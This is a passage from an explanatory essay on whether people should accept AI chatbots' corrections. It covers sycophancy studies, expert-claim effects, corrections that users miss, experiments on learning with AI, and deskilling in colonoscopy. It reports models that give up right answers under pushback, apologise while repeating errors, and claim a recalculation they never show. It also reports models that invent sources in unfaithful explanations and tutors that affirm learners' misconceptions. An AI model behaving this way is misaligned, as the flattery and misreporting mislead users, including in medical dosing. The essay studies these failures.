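Now suppose the AI gives way to 30% of objections whether it was right or wrong. It gives way on 240 right corrections and 60 wrong ones, and holds firm on 560 right ones and 140 wrong ones. The chance that a correction was right is 80% in both groups, so the user learns nothing from objecting about whether the correction was right. The same is true of an AI that always holds firm, such as an adviser instructed to defend an assigned answer, as in Jones and colleagues' experiments. If an AI gives way more often when it was right than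 when it was wrong, giving way is evidence for the correction, and a user who takes it as an admission of error will be misled.

### Whether models give way more when they are wrong

The most direct test is by Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They asked six models questions about a short program that updates two counters over many rounds, such as whether one counter ends above a certain number. They then replayed each conversation with and without an objection from the user, so they could subtract the changes a model would have made anyway.

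Two Anthropic models responded to pushback in opposite ways. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. The gap was 65 points when the user only expressed mild doubt. Sonnet usually responded to an objection by redoing the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies when there was no objection and in at least 70% after most of the polite objections, and about nine in ten of those replies ended on the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 17 points, when the user stated the opposite answer. It usually changed its answer without showing any working. In one reply it announced a recalculation, showed none, and gave a new wrong value.

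A change of answer is therefore better evidence of a mistake when it comes with new working. In a follow-up experiment, Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet either correct or faulty step-by-step working as its own earlier answer. When they expressed doubt in one wording, Sonnet corrected the faulty working 57% of the time and abandoned the correct working 6% of the time. With another wording, the rates were 38% and 4%. At those rates, a correction that started with an 80% chance of being right would have about a 30% chance if Sonnet gave way and an 86% to 90% chance if it held firm. This signal is more useful than the one in the illustration, but it comes from one model on one kind of puzzle.

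The illustration's rates are close to an earlier measurement. In *TRUTH DECAY*, Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025) challenged three models from 2024 up to seven times in a row. On hard multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku changed up to 50% of its wrong answers at a given turn and about 10% of its right ones. But each question had ten options, so a model that dropped one wrong answer could easily choose another.

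Repeated objections also lead AIs to abandon right answers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered 29% of these questions correctly after one round of negative feedback and 5% after seven, which is worse than guessing. If the AI in the illustration faced seven objections and each had the same independent effect, it would at some point abandon 52% of its right corrections and 99% of its wrong ones. When it backed down, the chance that its original correction was right would be 68%, compared with 44% after a single objection. A user who keeps objecting until the AI backs down therefore learns less from the change than one who objects once.

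Very small models do badly even with one objection. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) tested two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on trivia questions. After an objection, the models replaced 42% and 43% of their right answers with wrong ones, but only about 13% of their wrong answers with right ones. Asking such a model to double-check therefore usually makes its answers worse. The 13% figure does not measure how often the models gave way when they were wrong, because they may also have swapped one wrong answer for another.

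Models might give way more often when they are wrong because they are less sure of those answers. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models the same questions up to 100 times each to see how consistently they answered. They then suggested a new option that was always wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 switched to it 6–17% of the time, depending on the subject, where it had always given the same answer, and 16–30% of the time where its answers had varied. If models are also more often wrong when their answers vary, giving way would be a sign of error. But Guo and colleagues did not separate right first answers from wrong ones, and a model can be consistently wrong, as all five models were about the corrected European Union regulation.

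Alnasser and colleagues challenged 14 models, which kept their claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in under 2%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in only 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. About 96% of the models' answers to factual questions were right to begin with, so keeping them was usually correct. But with so few wrong answers, readers cannot tell from the study whether a model like GPT-5.2 would back down when it was wrong. If it keeps its claim in nearly every case, right or wrong, the user learns almost nothing from this about whether the claim is correct.

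An apology is a poor guide to whether a model has changed its answer. Replies with an apology kept the original claim 59% of the time, only somewhat less often than replies without one (68%). When a user said that 1989 seemed to be the wrong year for the fall of the Berlin Wall, one model agreed, apologised for the error and repeated 1989. The share of replies with an apology rose from 23% after mild challenges to 42% after strong ones, but the share of changed claims did not rise to match. The nurse would do better to check the dose in the chatbot's reply than to rely on its apology.

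All these experiments tested pushback against a model's answer to a question, not against its correction of something the user had said. A model that has already contradicted the user may be less likely to change its position, so the rates could differ for corrections.

### Users who sound like experts

An objection can also succeed because of who seems to be making it. Guo and colleagues introduced the same wrong option neutrally, as the user's own belief, or as the view of an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Models were generally more likely to switch as the claimed authority increased. *Pushback in a Haystack* found that some models contradicted a false statement in a request more explicitly when the user claimed to be a student than when the user claimed to be a professor.

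Claiming expertise does not make every model more likely to abandon a right answer. In Aamir and Bin Adil's experiment, one small model abandoned right answers 38% of the time when the user claimed to be an expert, compared with 50% when the user just asked if it was sure. The other model abandoned them about equally often in both cases.

A chatbot can sensibly give more weight to an expert's objection. An experienced nurse may know something about a patient that the chatbot does not, in which case her objection is better evidence than a trainee's. But her experience does not affect whether the chatbot multiplied two numbers correctly.

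A user's claim to authority can also make the test less reliable. Suppose mentioning a medical qualification makes the AI in the illustration give way 20 percentage points more often in both cases, so 70% of the time when it was wrong and 30% when it was right. When it gives way, there is then a 63% chance that it was right, so its giving way is no longer enough reason to reject the correction. A user can test a correction better by giving the chatbot any relevant facts she knows and leaving out her job title.

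### Corrections that users miss

Users can't object to a correction they have not noticed. *Pushback in a Haystack* tested how seven models respond to false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Some prompts asked directly whether a statement was true. Others mentioned it in passing while requesting study resources or academic papers. The models disputed the statement in 65% of their replies to these requests. The replies averaged 47 lines, but usually only two or three lines disputed the statement. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most of the replies that disputed it did so only indirectly, for example by calling it controversial.

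The researchers then ran a study with 300 people, 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese. Participants imagined being a student preparing for an exam. They read five AI replies and picked the best search terms from each, a task that hid the study's real purpose. Before and after reading each reply, they rated the accuracy of the student's statement, which was always false. Depending on the group, the replies refuted the statement explicitly, disputed it indirectly, affirmed it before disputing it indirectly, or only affirmed it.

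Even after the AI explicitly refuted a false statement, English speakers rated it inaccurate only 47% of the time, and German speakers 44%. After an indirect refutation, both groups did so 29% of the time. Chinese speakers did not show this pattern. Their beliefs changed significantly only when the reply affirmed the statement before disputing it indirectly. With about 25 people in each group for each language, that result could be due to chance. The Chinese speakers were also more educated on average, and the statements differed between languages.

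Some participants may have noticed the AI's disagreement without believing it, and the ratings don't distinguish them from those who noticed nothing. But people were less likely to reject the statement when the AI disputed it indirectly, which suggests that many missed the dispute. The search-term task drew their attention elsewhere, as a real request for study resources would. Unlike the student with her essay, they were reading about someone else's claim and had no answer of their own to defend.

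Some apparent resistance to AI corrections is therefore a failure to notice them. If the chatbot tells the student in the middle of a long list of books that her date "needs a minor adjustment", and she writes 1658 again in her next message, she appears to have rejected a correction that she may not have noticed. In WildChat, users pushed back after about a fifth of the clearest challenges, and some of that pushback may be repetition of this kind. A user who wants to know whether her claim is wrong would do better to ask directly, because the models disputed false statements more often and more explicitly when the prompt asked whether the statements were true.

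### Four ways to push back

Once the nurse has noticed the correction, she can question it in several ways, some of which rely more than others on how the chatbot reacts.

| Kind of pushback | What the nurse might do | What she can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Bare doubt | Ask "Are you sure?" | Whether the chatbot gives the same dose again |
| Request for reasons | Ask it to show each step | Which step, if any, contains a mistake |
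| Counterargument | Point out that it may have read kilograms as pounds | Whether it has a good answer to that point |
| Outside source | Look up the dose in the hospital's dosing guide | Whether the dose is right, whatever the chatbot replies |

Expressing doubt without giving a reason is the easiest way to push back, but the user can learn from the reply only if she knows how the model tends to respond, which varies with the wording of the doubt. Huang and Zhang measured how often models changed their verdicts on moral questions, but not whether those verdicts were correct. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 points more often than usual when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed mild doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer 13 points more often in response to the opposite opinion and 22 points more often in response to mild doubt. A chatbot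 that resists one kind of objection may give way easily to another.

Questioning a model's reasoning may be safer than telling it that its answer is wrong. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) found that telling a model it had made a mistake led it to abandon right answers, while criticism of the reasoning alone produced no such changes in GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-5.2. However, the test covered only 20 right answers per model, and zero changes in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%.

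A request for reasons gives the nurse steps she can check herself, even if the chatbot does not change its answer. If she does not read them, asking for the steps may make the chatbot's firmness a less reliable sign that its answer is right. In the experiment with planted working, Sonnet was less likely to abandon a right answer when it was given with full correct working than when it was given alone. But faulty working also made Sonnet less likely to give up the wrong answer it led to, by 29 and 41 percentage points under the two wordings of doubt.

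Asking why a chatbot changed its answer is less useful. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) sorted the explanations models gave after abandoning correct answers. Between 76% and 95% were after-the-fact arguments about the subject of the question, and at most 1.4% were faithful accounts of why the answer had changed. When a prompt attributed the wrong answer to experts, 23% of the explanations appealed to a source the model had made up. If the chatbot switches back to the nurse's larger dose and offers a pharmacological reason, she should check that reason as carefully as the original correction.

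A counterargument lets the nurse raise a point that the chatbot may have overlooked. But models also abandon correct answers when given plausible arguments for false ones. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) asked seven models multiple-choice questions and, whenever a model answered correctly, showed it an argument for a wrong option. The models did not use extended reasoning. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned the fewest correct answers, at 17.5%, while GPT-5.1 abandoned 23% and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97%. On average, the models abandoned 21% of their correct answers in elementary mathematics and 81% in moral disputes, where it is easier to build a plausible case for another answer.

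Nikeghbal and colleagues' results limit what a user can infer from a concession, though the study did not test whether good arguments could correct wrong answers. Suppose GPT-5.1 had an 80% chance of being right and gave way to every counterargument when it was wrong. After it gave way, there would still be a 48% chance that its original answer was right. On the same assumptions, the chance for Llama 3.1 8B would stay at about 80%. The nurse can learn more from how the chatbot answers her point about kilograms than from whether it concedes, because she can check the units herself.

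A check against an outside source does not depend on how easily the chatbot backs down. Suppose the hospital's guide is right 99% of the time, its errors are independent of the chatbot's, and either the nurse's dose or the chatbot's must be right. Suppose also that the chatbot's dose has an 80% chance of being right before the check. That chance rises to 99.7% if the guide agrees with the chatbot and falls to about 4% if it agrees with the nurse. The objection in the illustration moved the chance only to 88% or 44%.

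The nurse could also paste the guide's entry into the chat, but the chatbot may not accept it. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small models a reference note after the models answered a question wrongly. The note led them to the right answer 54–64% of the time on average. That rate fell to 40–56% when the same text appeared as the user's opinion, so a user who has a source should present it as one. The researchers did not test misleading notes, and a model that accepts every note would be no better at telling good evidence from bad.

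Making chatbots firmer may not help either. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist unsupported objections on a fact-checking task, it abandoned right answers 33 points less often, but it also used the reference notes to correct its wrong answers about 50 points less often. A chatbot trained this way might keep recommending a wrong dose after the nurse has shown it the right entry in the guide, though she can follow the guide whether or not the chatbot changes its answer.

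## Accepting corrections while learning

The nurse can look up a dose in the hospital's guide and understand what she finds. A learner is often in a worse position, because judging a correction requires knowledge she is still acquiring. A beginner in French who doubts a corrected verb ending can say little about why.

She should usually accept the correction anyway. Beginners make many mistakes, so most of the corrections they receive are right, as the earlier calculation showed. The chatbot usually knows far more than she does about school subjects. Most of what beginners study, such as spelling, dates and basic algebra, also has settled answers. A child who refused to spell "knife" with a k until someone gave her a good reason would learn to spell very slowly.

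But accepting a correction only fixes the work in front of her. She may make the same mistake next week.

### Noticing, repeating and using a correction

Language teachers have long faced this problem. If a pupil in a French lesson says "le table" instead of "la table", her teacher could respond in at least six ways.

| Type of feedback | What the teacher might say |
|---|---|
| Recast | "Yes, la table is big." |
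| Explicit correction | "No, we say la table." |
| Elicitation | "So this is...?" |
| Metalinguistic feedback | "Is that word masculine or feminine?" |
| Clarification request | "Sorry, what was that?" |
| Repetition | "Le table?" |

A recast or an explicit correction gives her the right form, while the other four leave her to work it out. After a recast, she may think the teacher was agreeing with her and miss the correction, or she may notice it and repeat "la table". She may also say "la table" next week without help, which is the best evidence that she has learned it.

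In *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake* (1997), Lyster and Ranta studied the middle stage, which they called uptake and defined as how pupils respond immediately after feedback. They analysed 18.3 hours of lessons in four primary-school classrooms where children learned ordinary subjects in French. The teachers mostly used recasts, which were poor at getting pupils to correct themselves. The four types of feedback that withhold the answer worked better.

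Part of this result follows from the definitions, since a pupil who has just heard "la table" can repeat it but can no longer work it out. The pattern also varies between classrooms. Lyster and Mori's *Interactional Feedback and Instructional Counterbalance* compared French lessons with 14.8 hours of Japanese ones. The largest share of repaired errors followed prompts (feedback that withholds the answer) in the French lessons and recasts in the Japanese ones.

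Immediate repair is also weak evidence of learning. A child may repeat "la table" without registering why, and another may say nothing but get it right the next week. Researchers have disagreed about how much recasts teach. Goo and Mackey argued that the field should stop comparing recasts with other feedback, and Lyster and Ranta responded by disputing the claim that the question of recasts and learning was settled.

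A chatbot that returns a corrected paragraph gives the learner something like a recast of every sentence at once. She can paste the new version into her essay without noticing which words have changed. Her acceptance rate would be 100%, but her next essay could contain all the same mistakes. Someone has to test her without the chatbot to find out whether she has learned anything.

### Practising with an AI and testing without it

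*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of this kind, carried out in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then sat an exam without notes or computers. Each exam question resembled one of the practice problems.

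During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others could use GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT at the time, and others could use GPT Tutor, which gave hints and was instructed never to give a full solution. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The table shows average scores, adjusted for differences such as earlier grades.

| | Books and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
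| Practice problems | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam without AI | 32% | 27% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by about half but lowered exam scores by about a sixth. Exam scores fell by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the harm could have been slight or fairly large.

Students seem to have copied from GPT Base. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" When Bastani and colleagues asked it that question ten times for each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. They estimate, using a statistical model, that GPT Base raised practice scores by about 36 points on problems it always got right and lowered them by about 9 points on problems where it always used a wrong method, compared with students having only their books.

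If students had learned those wrong methods, they should have done especially badly on the matching exam questions, but there was no clear sign that they did. They had apparently taken the answers without learning the methods, right or wrong. If so, a more accurate chatbot would have improved their practice scores without doing much for their exam results.

Students who used GPT Base did not realise they had learned less than the others, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they had not. A learner who feels that a correction has taught her something may therefore be mistaken.

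A student who asks for the answer before trying the problem receives advice rather than a correction, so most of this harm did not come from accepting corrections. A smaller experiment is more relevant, because some participants asked an AI to check their own work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the whole program on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

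The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the group without AI about 65%, a gap of 4.15 points out of 27. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which may have taught them this skill. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

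| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
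| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. The four who kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code received the most corrections and scored the lowest.

But nobody assigned people to these groups. Those four may have asked for so many corrections because they were struggling, and people who ask for explanations may be keener or more able to begin with. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and everyone was told to work as fast as possible, which discourages stopping to understand a correction.

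### Evidence from ordinary study

Both experiments gave people an AI and a task on the same day. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for the effects of AI in ordinary study, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require the student to move points on a plot.

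Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 26.9% in college, 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. On a related placement test, unsupervised students also sped up on word problems, but supervised students did not. This is strong evidence that many students were using AI when unsupervised.

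The evidence that they learned less is weaker. It comes from 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions on supervised placement tests, where the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had previously answered 60% of word problems correctly, they would now answer about 53% correctly. The margin of error runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds.

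On unsupervised tests, students' odds of answering a word problem correctly rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI is likely to explain why results fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. But the two changes could have different causes. Students who use a chatbot during an unsupervised test will score higher whether or not AI has harmed their learning, and a decline in reading skills could lower supervised scores on word problems. The researchers could not see who used AI, and the study times and test results came from different groups of students. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform.

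Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision, with or without AI. On later tests without AI, those who had used it scored 0.25 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile of the other group. The gain was still there a week later.

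The results probably differ because the AI replaced different parts of the students' work. Contractor and Reyes tested knowledge of the topic, and students with AI spent less time writing and more time looking for information about it. In the Turkish school, AI replaced the problem-solving that the exam tested. Graders also rated essays written with AI more highly, but this does not show that the students had become better writers.

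*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that it is hard to draw firmer conclusions about how AI affects learning because experiments can measure what people learn but cover few people, while records of AI use cover millions but seldom show what they learned. It reports that AI help often improves performance but leaves later unaided ability flat or lower, depending on the design. It does not claim to prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

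### Answers, hints and first attempts

GPT Tutor resembled the language teachers' prompts. It was instructed to ask what the student had done so far, point out and explain any mistake, and begin with the smallest useful hint. One problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student said the slope was 2, the tutor was to warn her that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope, so she would have to rearrange it herself to find 2/3.

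Students exchanged more messages with GPT Tutor than with GPT Base and more often described their own attempts. GPT Tutor avoided the harm to exam scores but produced no gain over books and notes. The hints may be only part of the reason it avoided the harm, because GPT Tutor also had the teachers' correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. To separate the effect of the hints from the effect of this extra information, researchers would need to test a chatbot that had the solutions and gave them to students.

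Showing a solution can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people, in which learning gains on mathematics problems were 17% with help written by ChatGPT and 1.85% without help. A worked solution gives a learner something to study if she reads the steps, but the students in Turkey could get the answer without reading any.

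A correction after an attempt has an advantage over a solution given at the start, because the learner can compare it with what she did. She can see that her method was sound until the third line, or that she had misunderstood the question. But she may still skip the comparison, as the programmers who kept asking for fixes perhaps did. She could ask the chatbot to say which line contains a mistake without correcting it, try again, and only then look at the right version. The next day she could try a similar problem without the chatbot.

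Companies now sell similar tools. Anthropic mentions the learning and explanatory modes in its programming tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI's Study Mode in ChatGPT, which all aim to build understanding. The evidence for GPT Tutor gives some reason to expect these modes to do less harm than an ordinary chatbot, but it does not show that they teach more than a textbook. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* is more encouraging about a related skill, reporting that AI mentoring that emphasised strategy and was barred from giving answers could help disadvantaged students manage their own learning.

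A learner can also leave a study mode. The Turkish students could not open another website, and a teacher was in the room. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter instructions. A student who only wants to finish her homework will probably switch to a chatbot that gives the answer.

A better model may not help students learn more. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combined the results of many studies, found no reliable difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, although GPT-4 is much more capable than its predecessor. The studies could have missed a real difference.

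In a review of classroom evidence, Microsoft (2025) advises schools not to introduce AI until students have mastered the basics of a subject. The case for accepting corrections is strongest for beginners, but it is compatible with this advice if they do the work first. A beginner has good reason to believe the chatbot when it says her answer is wrong, but not to let it produce the answer for her.

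### When nobody corrects the learner

Too few corrections can also hold a learner back. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning tried to repair two faulty programs, each with four planted mistakes. They wrote down what they thought was wrong and then worked with a chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a more corrective one for the other, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

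Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, a gain not reliably different from zero. They brought misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to a similar degree, but the sycophantic chatbot supported more of their wrong ideas. One student said "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot" after spending several messages on an irrelevant fix.

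The students also rated their confidence in 12 statements about each program, before and after using the chatbot. The corrective chatbot moved their wrong beliefs towards the truth, while the sycophantic one had no detectable effect on those beliefs. The number of correct beliefs did not differ reliably between the two chatbots, so the corrections may have changed how sure students were more than whether they judged a statement true or false.

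Seven of the 24 noticed a difference related to sycophancy. Another five noticed something else, such as the tone or formatting, and the other 12 noticed nothing. Some attributed the difference to their own prompts, including one who blamed uninformed questions for doing worse with the sycophantic chatbot. A learner is therefore unlikely to realise that she needs a more critical chatbot.

Students could also reject good corrections. The corrective chatbot told one student that their program was overfitting, or learning its training examples too closely to work well on new ones. The student thought this impossible with only six features and ignored the suggested fix. The student later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed, and became less likely to believe the next correction.

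These results come from a small group whose scores varied widely. The corrective chatbot also had an unusual advantage, because another model had compared the students' ideas with the correct solutions and given it a list of their misconceptions. An ordinary chatbot would miss more mistakes and wrongly correct more good ideas.

Larger experiments on beliefs about money had similar results. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) asked American adults to rate their agreement with ten common misconceptions, such as ones about predicting markets from past performance, on a scale from −100 to 100. In their second study, 721 people then did one of four tasks. Some talked to a chatbot that tried to correct the misconception they held most strongly, some received a chatbot's response that discussed it without trying to correct it, some wrote down their own reasons for believing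 it, and the rest did an unrelated task.

The corrective chatbot reduced agreement with the misconception by 49 points compared with the unrelated task. On average, neither discussion without corrective intent nor writing down reasons made a detectable difference. But 27.6% of the discussion group became at least 5 points more convinced of the misconception, compared with 10.8% of those who did the unrelated task. The chatbot may have encouraged some of them directly. When Ross and colleagues separately asked the same model, GPT-4o, about the misconceptions, it agreed with several of them.

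Intent alone may not explain the difference, because only the corrective chatbot held a conversation of several turns. The researchers also removed people who sent fewer than three relevant messages, but only from the corrective chatbot's group. They kept 76% of that group and 99% of the discussion group. If nobody they removed had changed their mind, the effect would fall from 49 points to about 37. That is still large, so there is good evidence that a chatbot arguing for the truth can correct people.

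In another of their studies, the change lasted at least ten days among people who returned. Their agreement with the misconception had moved towards zero, so many had probably become unsure about it without rejecting it. As with the pupil who repeats "la table", this is progress, but it does not show that they would now invest differently.

Agreement fell by 54 points when the chatbot matched its arguments to the participant's level of financial knowledge, but by only about 26 when the arguments were well below that level. Participants who received the simpler arguments also thought the chatbot was less competent. A learner may therefore reject an accurate correction because the explanation sounds too simple.

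People who knew less about finance rated the chatbot as more credible and changed their minds more. This helped them because the corrections were right. Ross and colleagues did not test wrong ones, so the experiments cannot show whether the same people would have resisted a chatbot that argued for a misconception.

An AI tutor may also fail to challenge its students. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o simulate lessons in which a teacher discussed a bad argument with a student who believed it. In 53% of the lessons, the teacher never explicitly challenged the student. The researchers then built a tutor that asks for missing evidence, questions hidden assumptions, and refutes the argument once the student has stated it fully. Twenty people who tried it preferred it to ordinary chatbots, but their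 ratings do not show whether they became better at spotting fallacies on their own.

### When to accept nearly everything

A learner can reasonably accept nearly all of a chatbot's corrections if five conditions hold:

1. The chatbot is reliable on this subject at this level. Its record on French grammar says little about its grasp of Yoruba.
2. Mistakes will come to light later, for example when a teacher marks the work or a program fails to run.
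3. A wrong correction would do little harm. A student nurse can accept a corrected dose on a worksheet, but on the ward she has to check it.
4. The learner tried the task before asking.
5. The correction concerns a fact or a convention, and not what the learner wanted to say.

Trying first does not make a correction more likely to be right. It is on the list because a learner needs to find out what she can do alone, whereas someone who only wants a correct document does not. (Experienced workers face a different risk, which is losing skills they already have.)

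The other conditions can partly make up for each other. A learner can rely on a less accurate chatbot if a teacher will mark the work tomorrow, because the wrong corrections won't last long. If nobody will mark it, she needs a more accurate chatbot or a textbook to check against.

### A wrong correction in algebra

Even under good conditions, a beginner will sometimes accept a wrong correction. In an article published by KQED, a reporter describes testing Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot from the education charity Khan Academy, on a school algebra problem with negative exponents. Khanmigo marked the reporter's correct answer wrong and accepted it only after the reporter had typed it three times.

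Unlike the reporter, a beginner may not know when she is right. Suppose she correctly writes that 2⁻³ is 1/8, and a chatbot replies that the answer is −8. She has tried the problem, it is a matter of fact, little depends on it, and her teacher will mark it next week. If the chatbot is usually right about algebra, it is reasonable for her to accept the correction. Repeating her answer until the chatbot agrees would tell her little, since a chatbot may also abandon right answers when a user keeps disagreeing.

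The harm from a wrong correction depends on what a student learns from it. One wrong answer loses her a mark, but if she concludes that a negative exponent makes a number negative, she will get every similar problem wrong until somebody notices, and a week of practice may make the rule harder to unlearn.

She should therefore take more care over a correction that teaches her a rule than over one that changes a single answer. She can check this rule against what she already knows. The powers 2³, 2², 2¹ and 2⁰ are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so each step down halves the number. Three more steps give 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so her first answer was right. The check takes a minute, and it would have helped her understand the rule even if the chatbot had been right.

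### A second-language writer's phrase

The job applicant is also a learner, and he should accept most corrections to his grammar. Suppose the chatbot changes "informations" in his letter to "information". It also changes his line about working "with my sleeves rolled up, even in January" to "I am a hard worker".

The first change is a matter of convention, and he has no reason to resist it. English speakers do not use the plural, the chatbot is very reliable on such points, and he can remember the rule for his next letter.

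The second fails three of the conditions. The phrase expresses something he chose to say, a job may depend on the letter, and an employer who rejects him is unlikely to tell him it sounded like everyone else's. If he accepts the correction, he may never find out that he gave up a good sentence. He may also conclude that the image was bad English and stop trying to write such sentences.

The chatbot may still know better than he does how the phrase sounds to a native speaker. To use that knowledge and make the decision himself, he can paste the sentence into a new chat and ask what a reader would take it to mean, without saying what he intended. If the chatbot answers that he works hard whatever the conditions, he can keep the image. If it answers that his office is too warm, he needs to rewrite the sentence, but he can choose the new words himself.

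A good language teacher might first have asked him what he meant. Once he had explained the image, the teacher could have helped him express it in better English. The chatbot used a stock phrase to correct a sentence he may not have needed to change, and gave him no practice in saying what he wanted to say.

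## How repeated acceptance could weaken judgement

The job applicant loses one good sentence by accepting the chatbot's stock phrase, but if he accepts every such change for two years, he may stop trusting his own ear for English. People can also lose skills they already have. The nurse can spot a tenfold overdose today, but she might not be able to after years of taking a chatbot's word.

On a busy evening, someone checking doses might accept an AI's correction that she would have accepted even if it were wrong. Doing this once may not harm her judgement. If she does it every day, it is a habit, though she could still check a dose properly if asked. She has lost the ability only if she can't tell a right correction from a wrong one even when she tries.

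Her hospital could find out which by giving her a set of doses, some of them wrong, to check without the chatbot, and telling her that the result matters. If she does as well as she did two years ago, she has only a habit, and a change of routine may be enough to break it. If she does worse, she needs retraining.

### From a habit to a lost skill

The argument that the habit leads to the loss has three steps:

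1. Accepting corrections replaces practice at judging for oneself.
2. With less practice, the skill weakens.
3. People need the skill to catch the AI's errors.

If all three hold, the process feeds itself, because someone who catches fewer errors has less reason to stop accepting.

The first step is weaker for corrections than for advice. Suppose the nurse calculates 200 doses a month and the chatbot corrects five of them. If she accepts all five without checking them, she misses five chances to settle a disagreement, but she has still done 200 calculations, whereas she would have done none if she had asked the chatbot for every dose.

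However, she may calculate less carefully once she knows something will check her work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. In another, doctors moved their eyes less during bowel examinations when they also used AI to look for growths.

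A study of older software gives some support to the second step. Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* describes accountants who had relied on automated accounting software for more than a decade. When they lost the software, many had forgotten how to do certain routine tasks. But ten years is a long time, and the accountants had handed over whole tasks. Someone who still does the task and only has it corrected should forget more slowly.

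Whether the third step holds depends on the error. If the chatbot tells the nurse to give a child 60 tablets, she needs very little skill to refuse. She can catch many other errors by reading the hospital's dosing guide, even if she has forgotten how to work out a dose. She needs her own skill to catch a plausible error, such as a dose that suits most children but not a child with kidney disease.

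Even the most skilled individual cannot detect some AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a sepsis prediction system whose weakness went unnoticed in routine use until outsiders tested the system on patient records. The review also covers a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors despite their training in using AI.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

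The best-known evidence on skill at work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marked suspicious spots on the screen in real time, and the clinics used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

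The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. The margin of error for the fall is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

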